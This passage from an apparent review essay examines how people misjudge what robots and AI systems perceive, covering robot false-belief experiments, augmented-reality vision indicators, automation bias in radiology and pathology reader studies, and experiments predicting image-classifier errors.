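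Adults know that other people cannot see through a blackout curtain, but they have to guess what a robot's sensors can do. The researchers staged Pepper's answers, and the robot in the videos had no working vision, so no expectation about the curtain was right or wrong in the first two experiments. The glances show what people assume about an unfamiliar robot.

| Experiment | What participants had to judge | Result |
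|---|---|---|
| 1, blackout curtain (30 people) | Whether the robot saw the ball move | 11 of 13 expected that it had not |
| 1, clear curtain (30 people) | Whether the robot saw the ball move | 6 of 10 expected that it had |
| 2, blackout curtain and noisy containers (30 people) | Whether the robot heard the ball move | 8 of 8 expected that it had |
| 3, repeated trials (the 60 people from experiment 1) | What a robot with non-human sight would do | Correct predictions rose from 26% to 69% |
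| 4, written information (65 people) | What a robot with non-human senses would do | 63% correct with information, 44% without |

The totals in the results are smaller than the group sizes because, on average, only 38% of participants glanced at either arm in time. The others may have been unsure or looking elsewhere. The method doesn't measure how confident people were.

The results partly support belief projection. People who project their own senses onto Pepper should expect it to miss the move behind the blackout curtain, see it through the clear one and hear it when the containers are noisy. The blackout result fits, but anyone who knew that ordinary cameras cannot see through thick cloth would have made the same prediction. The clear curtain should have been an easy case for projection, yet participants split almost evenly. With ten usable glances, the experiment could have detected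 a very strong leaning but not a moderate one.

The noisy containers provide better evidence. To locate the ball by ear, Pepper would have had to learn which sound belonged to which container and realise that the sounds answered the question. Every participant whose glance the tracker recorded credited it with this ability. (The results section gives the side of these glances as left, which under the paper's own scheme would mean the opposite. Thellman and Ziemke interpret them as showing that people expected the robot to hear, so "left" is probably a slip.)

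People did well when they had no reason to doubt the robot's senses. In a warm-up trial before the first experiment's test, 20 of 22 glances went to the correct arm, and in the second experiment all 12 did. Participants readily treated Pepper as something that reports what it has seen, but they were less sure what it could see.

### Watching the robot and reading about it

The third experiment tested whether people could learn from a robot that defied their expectations. Pepper kept pointing to the ball's new position when it was behind the blackout curtain, as if it could see through the cloth, and to the old position when it was behind the clear one. The share of correct predictions over five trials was 26%, 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%, so most of the improvement came after people had seen the robot's response once.

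But participants may not have learned anything about the robot's sight. The direction in which the experimenter moved the ball alternated between left to right and right to left from trial to trial, so the robot's correct arm alternated too. Someone who noticed this pattern could have predicted the next answer without thinking about curtains. Testing participants with a new obstacle, such as a cardboard screen, would have shown whether they had learned what the robot could see through.

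In the fourth experiment, half of the participants read a description of the robot's senses before each of three trials. Thellman and Ziemke found no significant overall benefit and concluded that verbal information might not help much. But participants who read the description did better by 19 percentage points. If the predictions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −4 to 41 points, so the experiment could not rule out a large benefit.

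The descriptions also changed from trial to trial. Participants first read that the robot could see through structures opaque to humans, then that it could not see through transparent ones, and finally that it could neither see through opaque ones nor locate objects by sound. The later descriptions may have been confusing or hard to believe because the same model of robot appeared each time. In the first trial, before any contradiction, the description raised the share of correct predictions by 42 points (p = 0.02). This gives some reason to think that a clear statement about a robot's senses can help.

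### Bodies, heads and missing cameras

Pepper has a head and eyes, which might encourage people to assume that it sees as they do. Researchers have studied how a robot's appearance affects perspective-taking, the tendency to process a scene from another's viewpoint. In one on-screen task, people count the dots in a room more slowly if another figure in the room cannot see all of them. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Currie, McDonough and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which a robot with a human-like body had this effect, but one with a cat-like body did not. It made no difference whether the robot had a human-like head or a camera for a head, or whether it was switched on.

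A switched-off robot sees nothing, so this effect cannot simply reflect what people believe the robot sees. The figure's body may just direct attention towards some of the dots, as the original researchers acknowledged. Such experiments therefore do not show whether eyes or a head lead people to overestimate a robot's field of view.

People also assume that robots without obvious cameras can see. In *Bot Appétit!*, Ringe, Thiele and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to arrange a virtual kitchen for cooking with a robot and analysed recordings from 22 of them. Each person worked with two of 11 robots, which ranged from Pepper to Spot, a four-legged machine with an added arm. Participants gave fewer tasks to robots that seemed too small or had crude grippers, but with a couple of exceptions they did not worry about cameras, and gave tasks even to robots with no clear sign of visual sensors.

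The researchers had told participants to act as if the robot could perform any step of the recipe. This could explain why participants ignored the cameras, but they did not follow the instruction when it came to size and grippers. Ringe and colleagues suggest that people infer a robot's senses from its limbs, so they assume that a robot with an arm can see where to move it. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for larger studies.

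*Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack* (Rueben, Klow and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar finding from a field study of a much less human-like robot, which stored shoes during a yoga class. Over six weeks, the researchers conducted 28 interviews with six people who encountered the robot, and participants attributed sensing abilities to it where no sensors were visible. People can therefore assume that a robot senses its surroundings even if it has no human-like face, though a face might still affect how much they think it senses.

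### The edge of a robot's view

A robot's camera may cover much less of a room than a person's eyes do. The Pepper robot's horizontal field of view is 54.4 degrees, compared with over 180 for a person. At one metre, its camera covers a strip only about 1.03 metres wide unless the robot turns its head. In a 2021 study by Han, Phillips and Yanco, a person asked a robot for a cup that lay outside its camera's view. Participants assumed the robot could see the cup, and wanted an explanation when it did not hand the cup over.

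*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of showing people the limit of what a robot can see. The 41 participants wore a headset that added virtual objects to their view of a real Pepper robot. They were asked to assemble a toy aeroplane using parts and tools on a table in front of the robot. When they needed a part or tool, they asked the robot to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. The experimenters did not tell them whether they were right.

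Two of the indicators were on the robot's head, one making its eye sockets deeper and the other placing blocks beside its eyes. For the sockets, the researchers set each eyeball back until lines from its centre past the socket's edges formed an angle of 54.4 degrees. An opening 4 centimetres wide, for example, would need a depth of 2 / tan 27.2°, or about 3.9 centimetres. The other two indicators marked the limit on the table, one with panels extending from the robot's head to the table and the other with blocks on the table alone.

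| Indicator | Correct guesses | Average confidence (1 to 7) | Confidence of those who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 41 (66%) | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Panels from head to table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) | 5.9 | Not reported (one person) |

The counts are reconstructed from the percentages, which appear to be based on one guess per person. They measure whether people could tell if an object was in the robot's view, not how many degrees they misjudged the view by.

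Wang and colleagues compared each result with the 50% expected from guessing, but a better benchmark is the score of someone who assumes that Pepper sees everything. That person would have been right about 62.5% of the time, because two of the four objects were always in view, one was in view half of the time, and one never was. This is close to the 66% that participants achieved without an indicator. Like the imaginary operator who assumes that a system is always right, this person would score reasonably well without knowing the limits of what Pepper can see. The researchers did not separate guesses about visible objects from guesses about hidden ones, so it is unclear how many participants made this assumption.

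The 41 participants made only two more correct guesses with blocks beside the robot's eyes than with the unmarked robot, but eight more with deeper eye sockets. Wang and colleagues suggest that people could imagine looking out of such sockets themselves. If so, this design helps people guess correctly when they project their own vision onto the robot. Blocks on the table led to the most correct guesses, but everyone saw the table designs after the others, so practice may have helped.

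The headset's images are semi-transparent, so participants could see objects through the panels, and some mistook the panels for beams of vision. One thought the robot could see a screwdriver because a "flare illuminated" it, when the panel was supposed to show that the screwdriver was out of view. The four people who guessed wrongly with the panels were very confident, but four is too few to establish that the design causes overconfidence.

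Confidence was otherwise mostly unrelated to accuracy. The statistical tests gave moderate evidence of no difference in confidence between the unmarked robot and any of the four designs. Blocks on the table therefore seem to have corrected people's beliefs without making them much more confident. People who saw the unmarked robot were already fairly confident, including those who were wrong.

The participants were 18 to 30 years old and from one university, and the robot kept its head still. Marking the edge of the camera's view also does not show which objects the software has recognised. The software may fail to detect a screwdriver that lies well inside the blocks.

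Other overlays show what a robot plans to do. *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, a news article from NYU Tandon, describes a study in which a smartphone displayed a robot's goals, planned routes and safety zones over the real scene. People became significantly better at anticipating the robot's behaviour and identifying hazards. Someone who can see the planned route may predict the next turn correctly without knowing which obstacles the robot has detected.

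### From a short encounter to months of work

Most of these experiments record people's first guesses about a robot. Thellman and Ziemke expected their results to apply to real encounters because an analysis of two decades of false-belief research found that results differed little whether the character was a puppet, a person on video or someone in the room. But children can treat a puppet as if it had human eyes, whereas a robot's senses may differ from a person's.

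People who work beside robots also have far longer to form beliefs about them. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, point out that most studies of people and robots last less than an hour, whereas warehouse staff may see robots all day for years. Their own studies at Amazon included 30- to 60-minute sessions in which workers walked around a robot and commented on it. When the robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, one worker concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person. The stop was evidence about the brakes, but not about whether the robot could detect people. Across the studies, workers wanted robots to indicate when they had sensed someone.

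*Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell et al., 2025) followed 31 nursing staff who worked beside a robot for up to five weeks. The robot patrolled a rehabilitation unit day and night and alerted the staff's phones if it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. Staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot, including how it detected standing people and closed doors, and rated how sure they were of each answer.

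Some staff were asked questions whose answers neither the tutorial nor their work with the robot had revealed. On these questions, people who had worked with the robot for up to a week were right 20% of the time, and those with at least a month's experience were right 17% of the time. Each question had five options, so both groups did about as well as chance. Yet the more hours people had spent logged in to the robot's app, the surer they were of their answers to these questions (r = 0.30) and the less often they were right (r = −0.40).

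The fall in accuracy is less certain than the rise in confidence. The correlations come from 67 questionnaires, many of them from the same people, and holidays and shift changes meant different staff answered in different weeks. The comparison also excludes staff who had asked the app for a relevant explanation, because they could have learned the answer. Even on questions that staff could have learned to answer, confidence rose clearly with use (r = 0.62), while accuracy showed no significant change (r = 0.10).

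Pepper's audience improved after seeing one answer that contradicted their assumption, but the nursing staff seldom had such clear evidence of how their robot detected things. Their robot reported a closed door when it could find no path into the room. A nurse who thought it recognised door handles would still see the alert she expected at a closed door. She might discover her mistake only if, say, a laundry trolley blocked an open doorway and the robot reported the door as closed.

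## Reader studies in diagnostic imaging

In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same medical images with and without AI, and researchers compare both sets of readings with a reference diagnosis. The reference may come from a biopsy, years of follow-up or a panel of experts. Readers usually wait several weeks between sessions so that they forget the images. In the best designs, half start with the AI and half start without it, because practice gained in the first session could otherwise look like a benefit of the AI.

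Unlike the robot experiments, these studies seldom ask people to predict what the machine will do. Readers give their own diagnosis, which shows how far they relied on the AI and whether it helped them. Researchers often use images the AI gets wrong, or make up wrong outputs, because a reader who agrees with a correct output may have reached the same conclusion alone.

### Wrong suggestions and false marks

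Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale called BI-RADS, on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

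In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial program that marks brain scans for possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists examined 20 scans with and without the marks, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

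| Readers' experience | Dratsch and colleagues: correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion | Kim and colleagues: harmless spots rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, no AI | The same spots with a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

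Experience offered some protection in both experiments, but even the very experienced mammogram readers gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not tested the radiologists without AI, so the fall in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions doesn't measure how much harm the wrong ones did. If the inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

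Kim and colleagues included readings without AI, so their comparison is cleaner, although each experience group had only three people. The false marks also led inexperienced readers to recommend more follow-up MRI scans. They recommended one for 21 of the 30 harmless findings when the program had marked them and for nine when it had not. These readers also benefited most from the program, detecting 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

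Knowing how common aneurysms are might explain some of the protection that experience gives. About 2% of people have one, so most of the program's marks can be false even if it is fairly accurate, as in the earlier example of cars braking for bridges. A radiologist who has learned that most marks are false has good reason to check each one sceptically.

### Pathologists and a low confidence score

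After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed showing users the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues tested a system with a similar feature in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025). Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue with and without an AI model that suggested a diagnosis and displayed a saliency map and a confidence score. The score measured the margin between the model's top two diagnoses. The paper draws lessons for training young pathologists, but at least seven of the eight participants were already board-certified.

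The pathologists missed an invasive carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings with the AI, compared with about 54 without it. In 19 of the 35 misses, the model was also wrong, always with a low confidence score. In five of those 19, the pathologist had made the correct diagnosis without AI. The less experienced pathologists followed badly wrong predictions despite the low score, whereas two specialists who also missed carcinomas chose a diagnosis closer to the correct one.

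In 15 other readings, the model had correctly identified a carcinoma, usually with high confidence, and the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis. Pathologists therefore missed carcinomas more often by rejecting correct output than by abandoning a correct diagnosis because of the AI. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions, which might reduce overreliance but would not help readers who reject correct, high-confidence predictions.

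### What following wrong advice says about belief

Suppose a radiologist would have graded a mammogram 2 but changes her mind after the AI suggests 4. She may falsely believe that the AI detected a lesion she overlooked, or she may have no opinion about what it detected and simply think that it is usually right.

The second explanation fits Dratsch and colleagues' experiment well. By the formula used earlier for cruise control, a reader with no prior opinion who has just seen ten correct suggestions should expect about one in 12 to be wrong. In fact, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. She could reasonably have deferred to the system on a difficult mammogram, given the evidence she had. She would have been mistaken about how often the system errs, without holding any belief about what it had registered in that image.

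Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

Researchers can learn more about what readers believe by asking them why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a grade, their reasons were divided fairly evenly among findings they had overlooked but the AI had highlighted, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence,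 they did so mainly because of greater trust in the AI, so a reader can become surer of a diagnosis without noticing anything new in the image.

Many of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the program's makers must have tuned it to catch as many aneurysms as possible, and they worried little about any it might miss. The experiment was a poor test of that belief because the researchers had selected scans for the program's true and false marks rather than for aneurysms it missed.

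A more direct test would ask readers to predict what the AI will mark before they see its output, and afterwards to point to the feature they think it responded to. A reader who accepts a wrong suggestion but cannot point to such a feature would be deferring to the AI's reputation.

### Saliency maps beside the suggestion

Saliency maps, usually called heatmaps in medical research, might help readers notice that an AI has responded to the wrong part of an image. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 92 radiologists, who each graded both breasts on 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. In one experiment, one group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a saliency map, and a third could open both the map and a chart of case attributes, such as the shape of a mass and the patient's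 age.

The amount of explanation did not significantly affect the radiologists' errors. In another experiment, all the radiologists could use the map and the chart, but some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. The videos made no significant difference either. Across both experiments, the radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

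These suggestions did not come from a real AI, and a senior radiologist drew the maps and rated the attributes, so even a plausible explanation could not be faithful to any model. The experiment shows how radiologists respond to a convincing picture, but not whether a faithful map would help them catch an error. It was also a weak test of the attributes, because radiologists opened them for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, while they opened the map in 83%. The seven groups averaged about 13 radiologists each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

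The radiologists might have done better by relying on the system more. Their overall accuracy was 64%, and copying every suggestion would have raised it to 73%. To be more accurate than the system, they needed to know which suggestions to reject, and the explanations did not noticeably help them with that.

A more recent experiment had a more encouraging result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists graded 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and finally with both the recommendations and saliency maps from Grad-CAM, a standard method. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one BI-RADS category.

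When the radiologists saw a changed recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without maps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. The maps also lowered the rate at which they abandoned a correct first grade for a wrong recommendation, from 33.9% to 17.2%. On the mammograms with unchanged recommendations, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and maps.

The order of the sessions weakens this evidence. Readers always used the maps last, when they were seeing every mammogram for the third time and had more experience with the AI. The sessions were at least a month apart, but practice could still account for some of the improvement. The odds of following a wrong recommendation fell by 44% after adjusting for other factors, compared with about 62% when calculated from the raw counts.

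The way the researchers created the errors may also have made them easier to spot. The maps probably came from the original model, so they would not have matched the recommendations the researchers changed. A reader might see a suspicious grade beside a map with little highlighted and conclude that something was wrong. When a model makes its own mistake, the map and the recommendation come from the same faulty computation, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

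### Radiographers and maps they disagreed with

Readers may judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 12 British radiographers with extra training in writing diagnoses from X-rays. Each examined 18 sets of arm, hand or shoulder X-rays. For each set, they gave their own diagnosis, then saw a Grad-CAM map from a real neural network, and then saw whether the network had classified the images as normal or abnormal.

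On images they considered abnormal, the radiographers disagreed completely with the map's location 45.8% of the time and agreed fully only 22.2% of the time. Yet their consensus diagnosis matched the network's on 26 of the 30 sets of X-rays. Their trust in the AI correlated more strongly with their agreement with the map (0.58) than with their agreement with the diagnosis (0.37).

The disagreements have at least two possible explanations. The network may have reached the right answer from an irrelevant part of the image, in which case the radiographers were right to trust it less. Or it may have used a relevant feature, such as the fracture, that the map located poorly. The radiographers could not tell which had happened by comparing the map with their own opinion. That comparison measures plausibility, and someone who judges the network by it is assuming that a good network uses the same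 parts of the image as a person would, which is a form of belief projection.

Greater trust in the AI did not come with greater willingness to follow it. Radiographers said in only two of 216 responses that its output would change their minds, and in 35 that it might. They had already committed to a diagnosis, and the changes they were asked about were hypothetical. The experiment also cannot show how accurate the radiographers were when the AI was right or wrong, because the researchers used the group's consensus as the correct diagnosis.

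### Explanations that exposed a biased model

An explanation is most likely to correct a mistaken belief when the model relies on a plainly irrelevant cue. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately created this situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. From April 2022 to January 2023, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes describing nine patients and assessed whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The medical news site MDedge reports that 226 clinicians received the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 received them without.

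Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models with a systematic bias. With the standard model and explanations, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. Patient Safety Learning (2023), in a summary with the same title, reports that the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and that the explanations did not mitigate this drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the explanations could have realised that the model was not responding to signs of lung disease.

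The fall in accuracy does not explain why clinicians failed to use the clue. They may have ignored the highlighting or not recognised what it covered. Ribs and lungs overlap on a chest X-ray, so a coloured patch may not show which of them the model used. Clinicians who expect the model to read an X-ray as they do would assume it used the lung. The clinicians in the study were hospital generalists, and radiologists might have noticed more.

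This experiment is stronger evidence against relying on image explanations than the one with hand-drawn maps, because here the explanations pointed to the cause of the errors. Clinicians might still be able to use such information if someone taught them that a model may use bone density as a shortcut and showed them an example. That would be closer to the general information about a system that pathologists requested in interviews.

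### Findings that the AI leaves unmarked

A reader may also miss a tumour because the AI has not marked it. Researchers first noticed this with computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on an image. In 2023, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues summarised studies in which radiologists using CAD were more likely to miss findings that the software had missed. In one, CAD helped readers detect relatively easy cancers but made them worse at detecting difficult ones. The risk was also higher when the marks were available from the start than when they appeared only after the radiologist had searched the image unaided.

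Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied the same problem with current AI. Ten experienced readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they examined the same mammograms with a commercial program that marked suspicious regions and scored them out of 100. The researchers had included 14 cancers that the program missed. The median reader detected 71% of these without AI and 39% with it.

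Less searching can explain only part of the fall in detection. On the cancers the program missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 without, a reduction of about 6%, while the share of these cancers they detected fell by almost half. How often their eyes came to rest does not show whether they looked at the tumour itself, so some may have skipped it. But many could have looked at it and decided that it was probably harmless because the program had not marked it.

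Readers also raised fewer false alarms with the AI. On 14 healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, on which the highest of the program's three scores was 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. They may have found the low scores reassuring. Simple obedience to the program does not explain the results, because readers who accepted every mark as a sign of cancer would have raised more false alarms.

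One possible explanation is that AI makes readers demand stronger evidence before they recall a patient for further tests. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports figures that help to distinguish this from a change in skill. Breast radiologists examined mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without, first unaided and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The last two rows of the table show *d′* and *c*, the measures introduced for surveys of drivers, calculated from these results. Here, *d′* describes how well readers separate cancers from healthy cases, and a negative *c* means that they lean towards recalling the patient.

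| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that readers recalled | 81% | 75% |
| Healthy cases that readers cleared | 67% | 86% |
| *d′* | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| *c* | −0.22 | 0.20 |

The radiologists became better at telling cancers from healthy cases, but they became more reluctant to recall anyone and so missed more cancers. The sessions always took place in the same order, so practice may have contributed to both changes. The radiologists also recalled far more patients in the experiment than radiologists had when they originally screened the same women, so their reluctance in the second session brought them closer to normal practice.

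An unmarked image can falsely reassure a radiologist, just as the absence of a camera warning can falsely reassure a Tesla driver. The risk depends on which tumours the AI tends to miss. Suppose the AI marks 95% of all cancers but only half of those that appear as a faint distortion. A radiologist who knows only the 95% figure would be far too reassured when the AI left such a distortion unmarked, even though the figure is correct.

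AI can also help by directing readers' attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists, AI led readers to concentrate more on suspicious areas and improved their accuracy, according to RSNA (2025). Relying on this guidance would be harmful when the AI overlooks a suspicious area, and test sets with many missed cancers are designed to reveal that harm.

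Evidence from real screening is more favourable to AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. If they had been dismissing many cancers because the AI had not marked them, more cancers should have come to light between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. These rates reflect only the net effect, so radiologists using AI may still have missed some cancers that would have been detected without it.

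### When trust and accuracy part ways

An AI system's explanations can raise clinicians' trust without helping them recognise errors. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the type of explanation.

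The five positive results are weak evidence of how clinicians use AI, because all five rely on self-reports. In one study, 295 Taiwanese physicians reported how willing they were to trust and use explainable AI. In another, 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations such as saliency maps had increased their trust. Neither result shows whether participants would have trusted the system less when it was wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

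The review's clearest case of greater reliance without better judgement is a 2023 study by Naiseh and colleagues, which did not involve images. They gave 41 physicians and pharmacists AI recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions. Participants were more inclined to accept a recommendation when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Explanations that increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice will improve decisions only if the advice is usually better than the clinician's own judgement.

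Annotations can also help less specialised readers interpret an image without making them more confident. In a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians and 106 radiologists diagnosed X-rays with AI advice, which sometimes included an annotation on the image. The annotations made the non-radiologists more accurate (p = 0.042) but did not significantly affect the radiologists' accuracy. Neither group became more confident in its diagnoses. The paper's title attributes the benefit to correct advice, so the result does not suggest that annotations protect readers from incorrect advice.

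Researchers who measure only trust would have judged the annotations ineffective and might have judged the chemotherapy explanations successful. To judge whether an explanation has corrected a belief, they need to report separately how often clinicians accept correct and incorrect output. Experiments with image models can test beliefs more directly because they ask people to predict the output.

### Written explanations

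A written explanation could in principle give the reason for a prediction, which a saliency map leaves out. If the biased model's display had shown a sentence saying that it predicted pneumonia because the patient's bones were thin, a clinician would not have had to interpret a coloured patch. But a vision-language model might produce a plausible sentence about a shadow in the lung even if the shadow had not determined the prediction.

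Sánchez notes that fluent, confident language could worsen automation bias by making an output seem more certain than it should, but he found no study that tested this directly. The closest evidence in his October 2026 review is a randomised trial in which 44 physicians received advice from a language model on six written cases. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the training did not fully protect them, but without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm.

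*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 breast imaging simulation, gave radiology residents a numerical estimate of cancer risk and a written "AI interpretation", both of which were sometimes deliberately wrong. The researchers counted a response as automation bias if it matched the incorrect suggestion, so they also counted residents who would have made the same mistake unaided. Because the wrong estimate and the wrong interpretation appeared together, it is hard to tell how much the interpretation contributed. Researchers could isolate its effect by giving all residents the same estimate and only half of them a written interpretation.

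## Experiments in which people predict an image model's answers

In experiments with image classifiers (programs that assign pictures to categories), researchers ask people to predict the model's output, which they seldom do in reader studies. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls this task forward simulation and credits Hase and Bansal (2020) with distinguishing it from counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees the model's answer to one input and then predicts its answer to an altered version. The main experiments with image models use forward simulation.

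### Barn or flagpole

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, the 2021 paper by Yang, Vong and colleagues, measured belief projection in 631 people. The researchers told them that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. The "robot" was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. In each of 150 trials, participants saw a photograph with two categories and chose the one they thought the robot would pick, without being told whether they were right.

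The classifier had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. For each mislabelled photograph, participants chose between the true category and the classifier's wrong answer. For example, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". Someone who assumes that the classifier sees what she sees would wrongly predict "barn".

| | Correct answers predicted (sensitivity) | Mistakes predicted (specificity) | All answers predicted (fidelity) |
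|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect projection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No explanation (76 people) | 85.26% | 32.54% | 49.83% |
| Examples and saliency maps (66 people) | 78.90% | 43.98% | 55.04% |

Tossing a coin would have predicted half of the classifier's mistakes. Participants without explanations predicted fewer than a third, because they usually chose the true category when the classifier had not. Even with explanations, people predicted fewer than half. The overall fidelity of participants without explanations was 49.83%, which looks like guessing, and their projection is visible only when correct answers and mistakes are scored separately.

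The pattern was stronger for more familiar categories, with participants better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its mistakes. Seven raters assessed familiarity by judging whether they could tell the categories in each pair apart. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, for example, but fewer can tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier.

This is good evidence that people use their own answer to predict the machine's, but there are two possible reasons. They may think that the classifier sees as they do, or they may think that it is usually right. Either way, a person who recognises a barn will predict "barn". To separate the two, researchers could ask people how likely the classifier is to be right about images that they themselves find hard. Only people who think it sees as they do should expect it to be less accurate on those images. Yang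 and colleagues also used the true category as a stand-in for what each person saw, rather than asking participants to classify the photographs themselves.

People can sometimes predict a machine's errors well. In 2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could anticipate the machine's answers across eight experiments with images made to mislead classifiers. In the first, 200 people saw 48 images that an evolutionary algorithm had generated to fool AlexNet, an older classifier, into recognising familiar objects such as a pinwheel or a bagel. For each image, they chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another image in the set.

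The answer options participants were given help to reconcile this result with the barn experiment. A generated pattern had no true category to distract participants, so they could choose whichever label it resembled more. Projection leads to the right prediction when the machine's mistake follows a resemblance that people can also see, but fails when people see the right answer and the machine gets it wrong.

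### Choosing examples for a simulated learner

The researchers chose the examples by Bayesian teaching, using a simulated learner that was also based on ResNet-50. For the barn photograph, the program searched for two pictures of flagpoles and two of barns that would lead this learner to the classifier's answer, "flagpole".

The learner compares how well the photograph fits each pair of examples:

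P(flagpole) = *f*(photograph given flagpole examples) / [*f*(photograph given flagpole examples) + *f*(photograph given barn examples)]

Here *f* measures how probable the photograph's visual features would be in a category that the two examples represent. If *f* were 0.09 for the flagpoles and 0.01 for the barns, the learner would answer "flagpole" with a probability of 0.9. The researchers drew 1,000 random pairs from each category, which gave a million possible sets of four. They counted a set as helpful if its probability was above 0.8. Other participants saw sets with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, including sets that pointed towards the wrong prediction.

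The saliency maps came from the same framework. The program applied 1,000 random masks to each photograph and recorded the probability the classifier assigned to its label each time. It then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those under which the label remained probable. On the barn photograph, the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building. A participant who noticed this could suspect that the classifier had misclassified the thin pole as a flagpole.

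### Better predictions or more doubt

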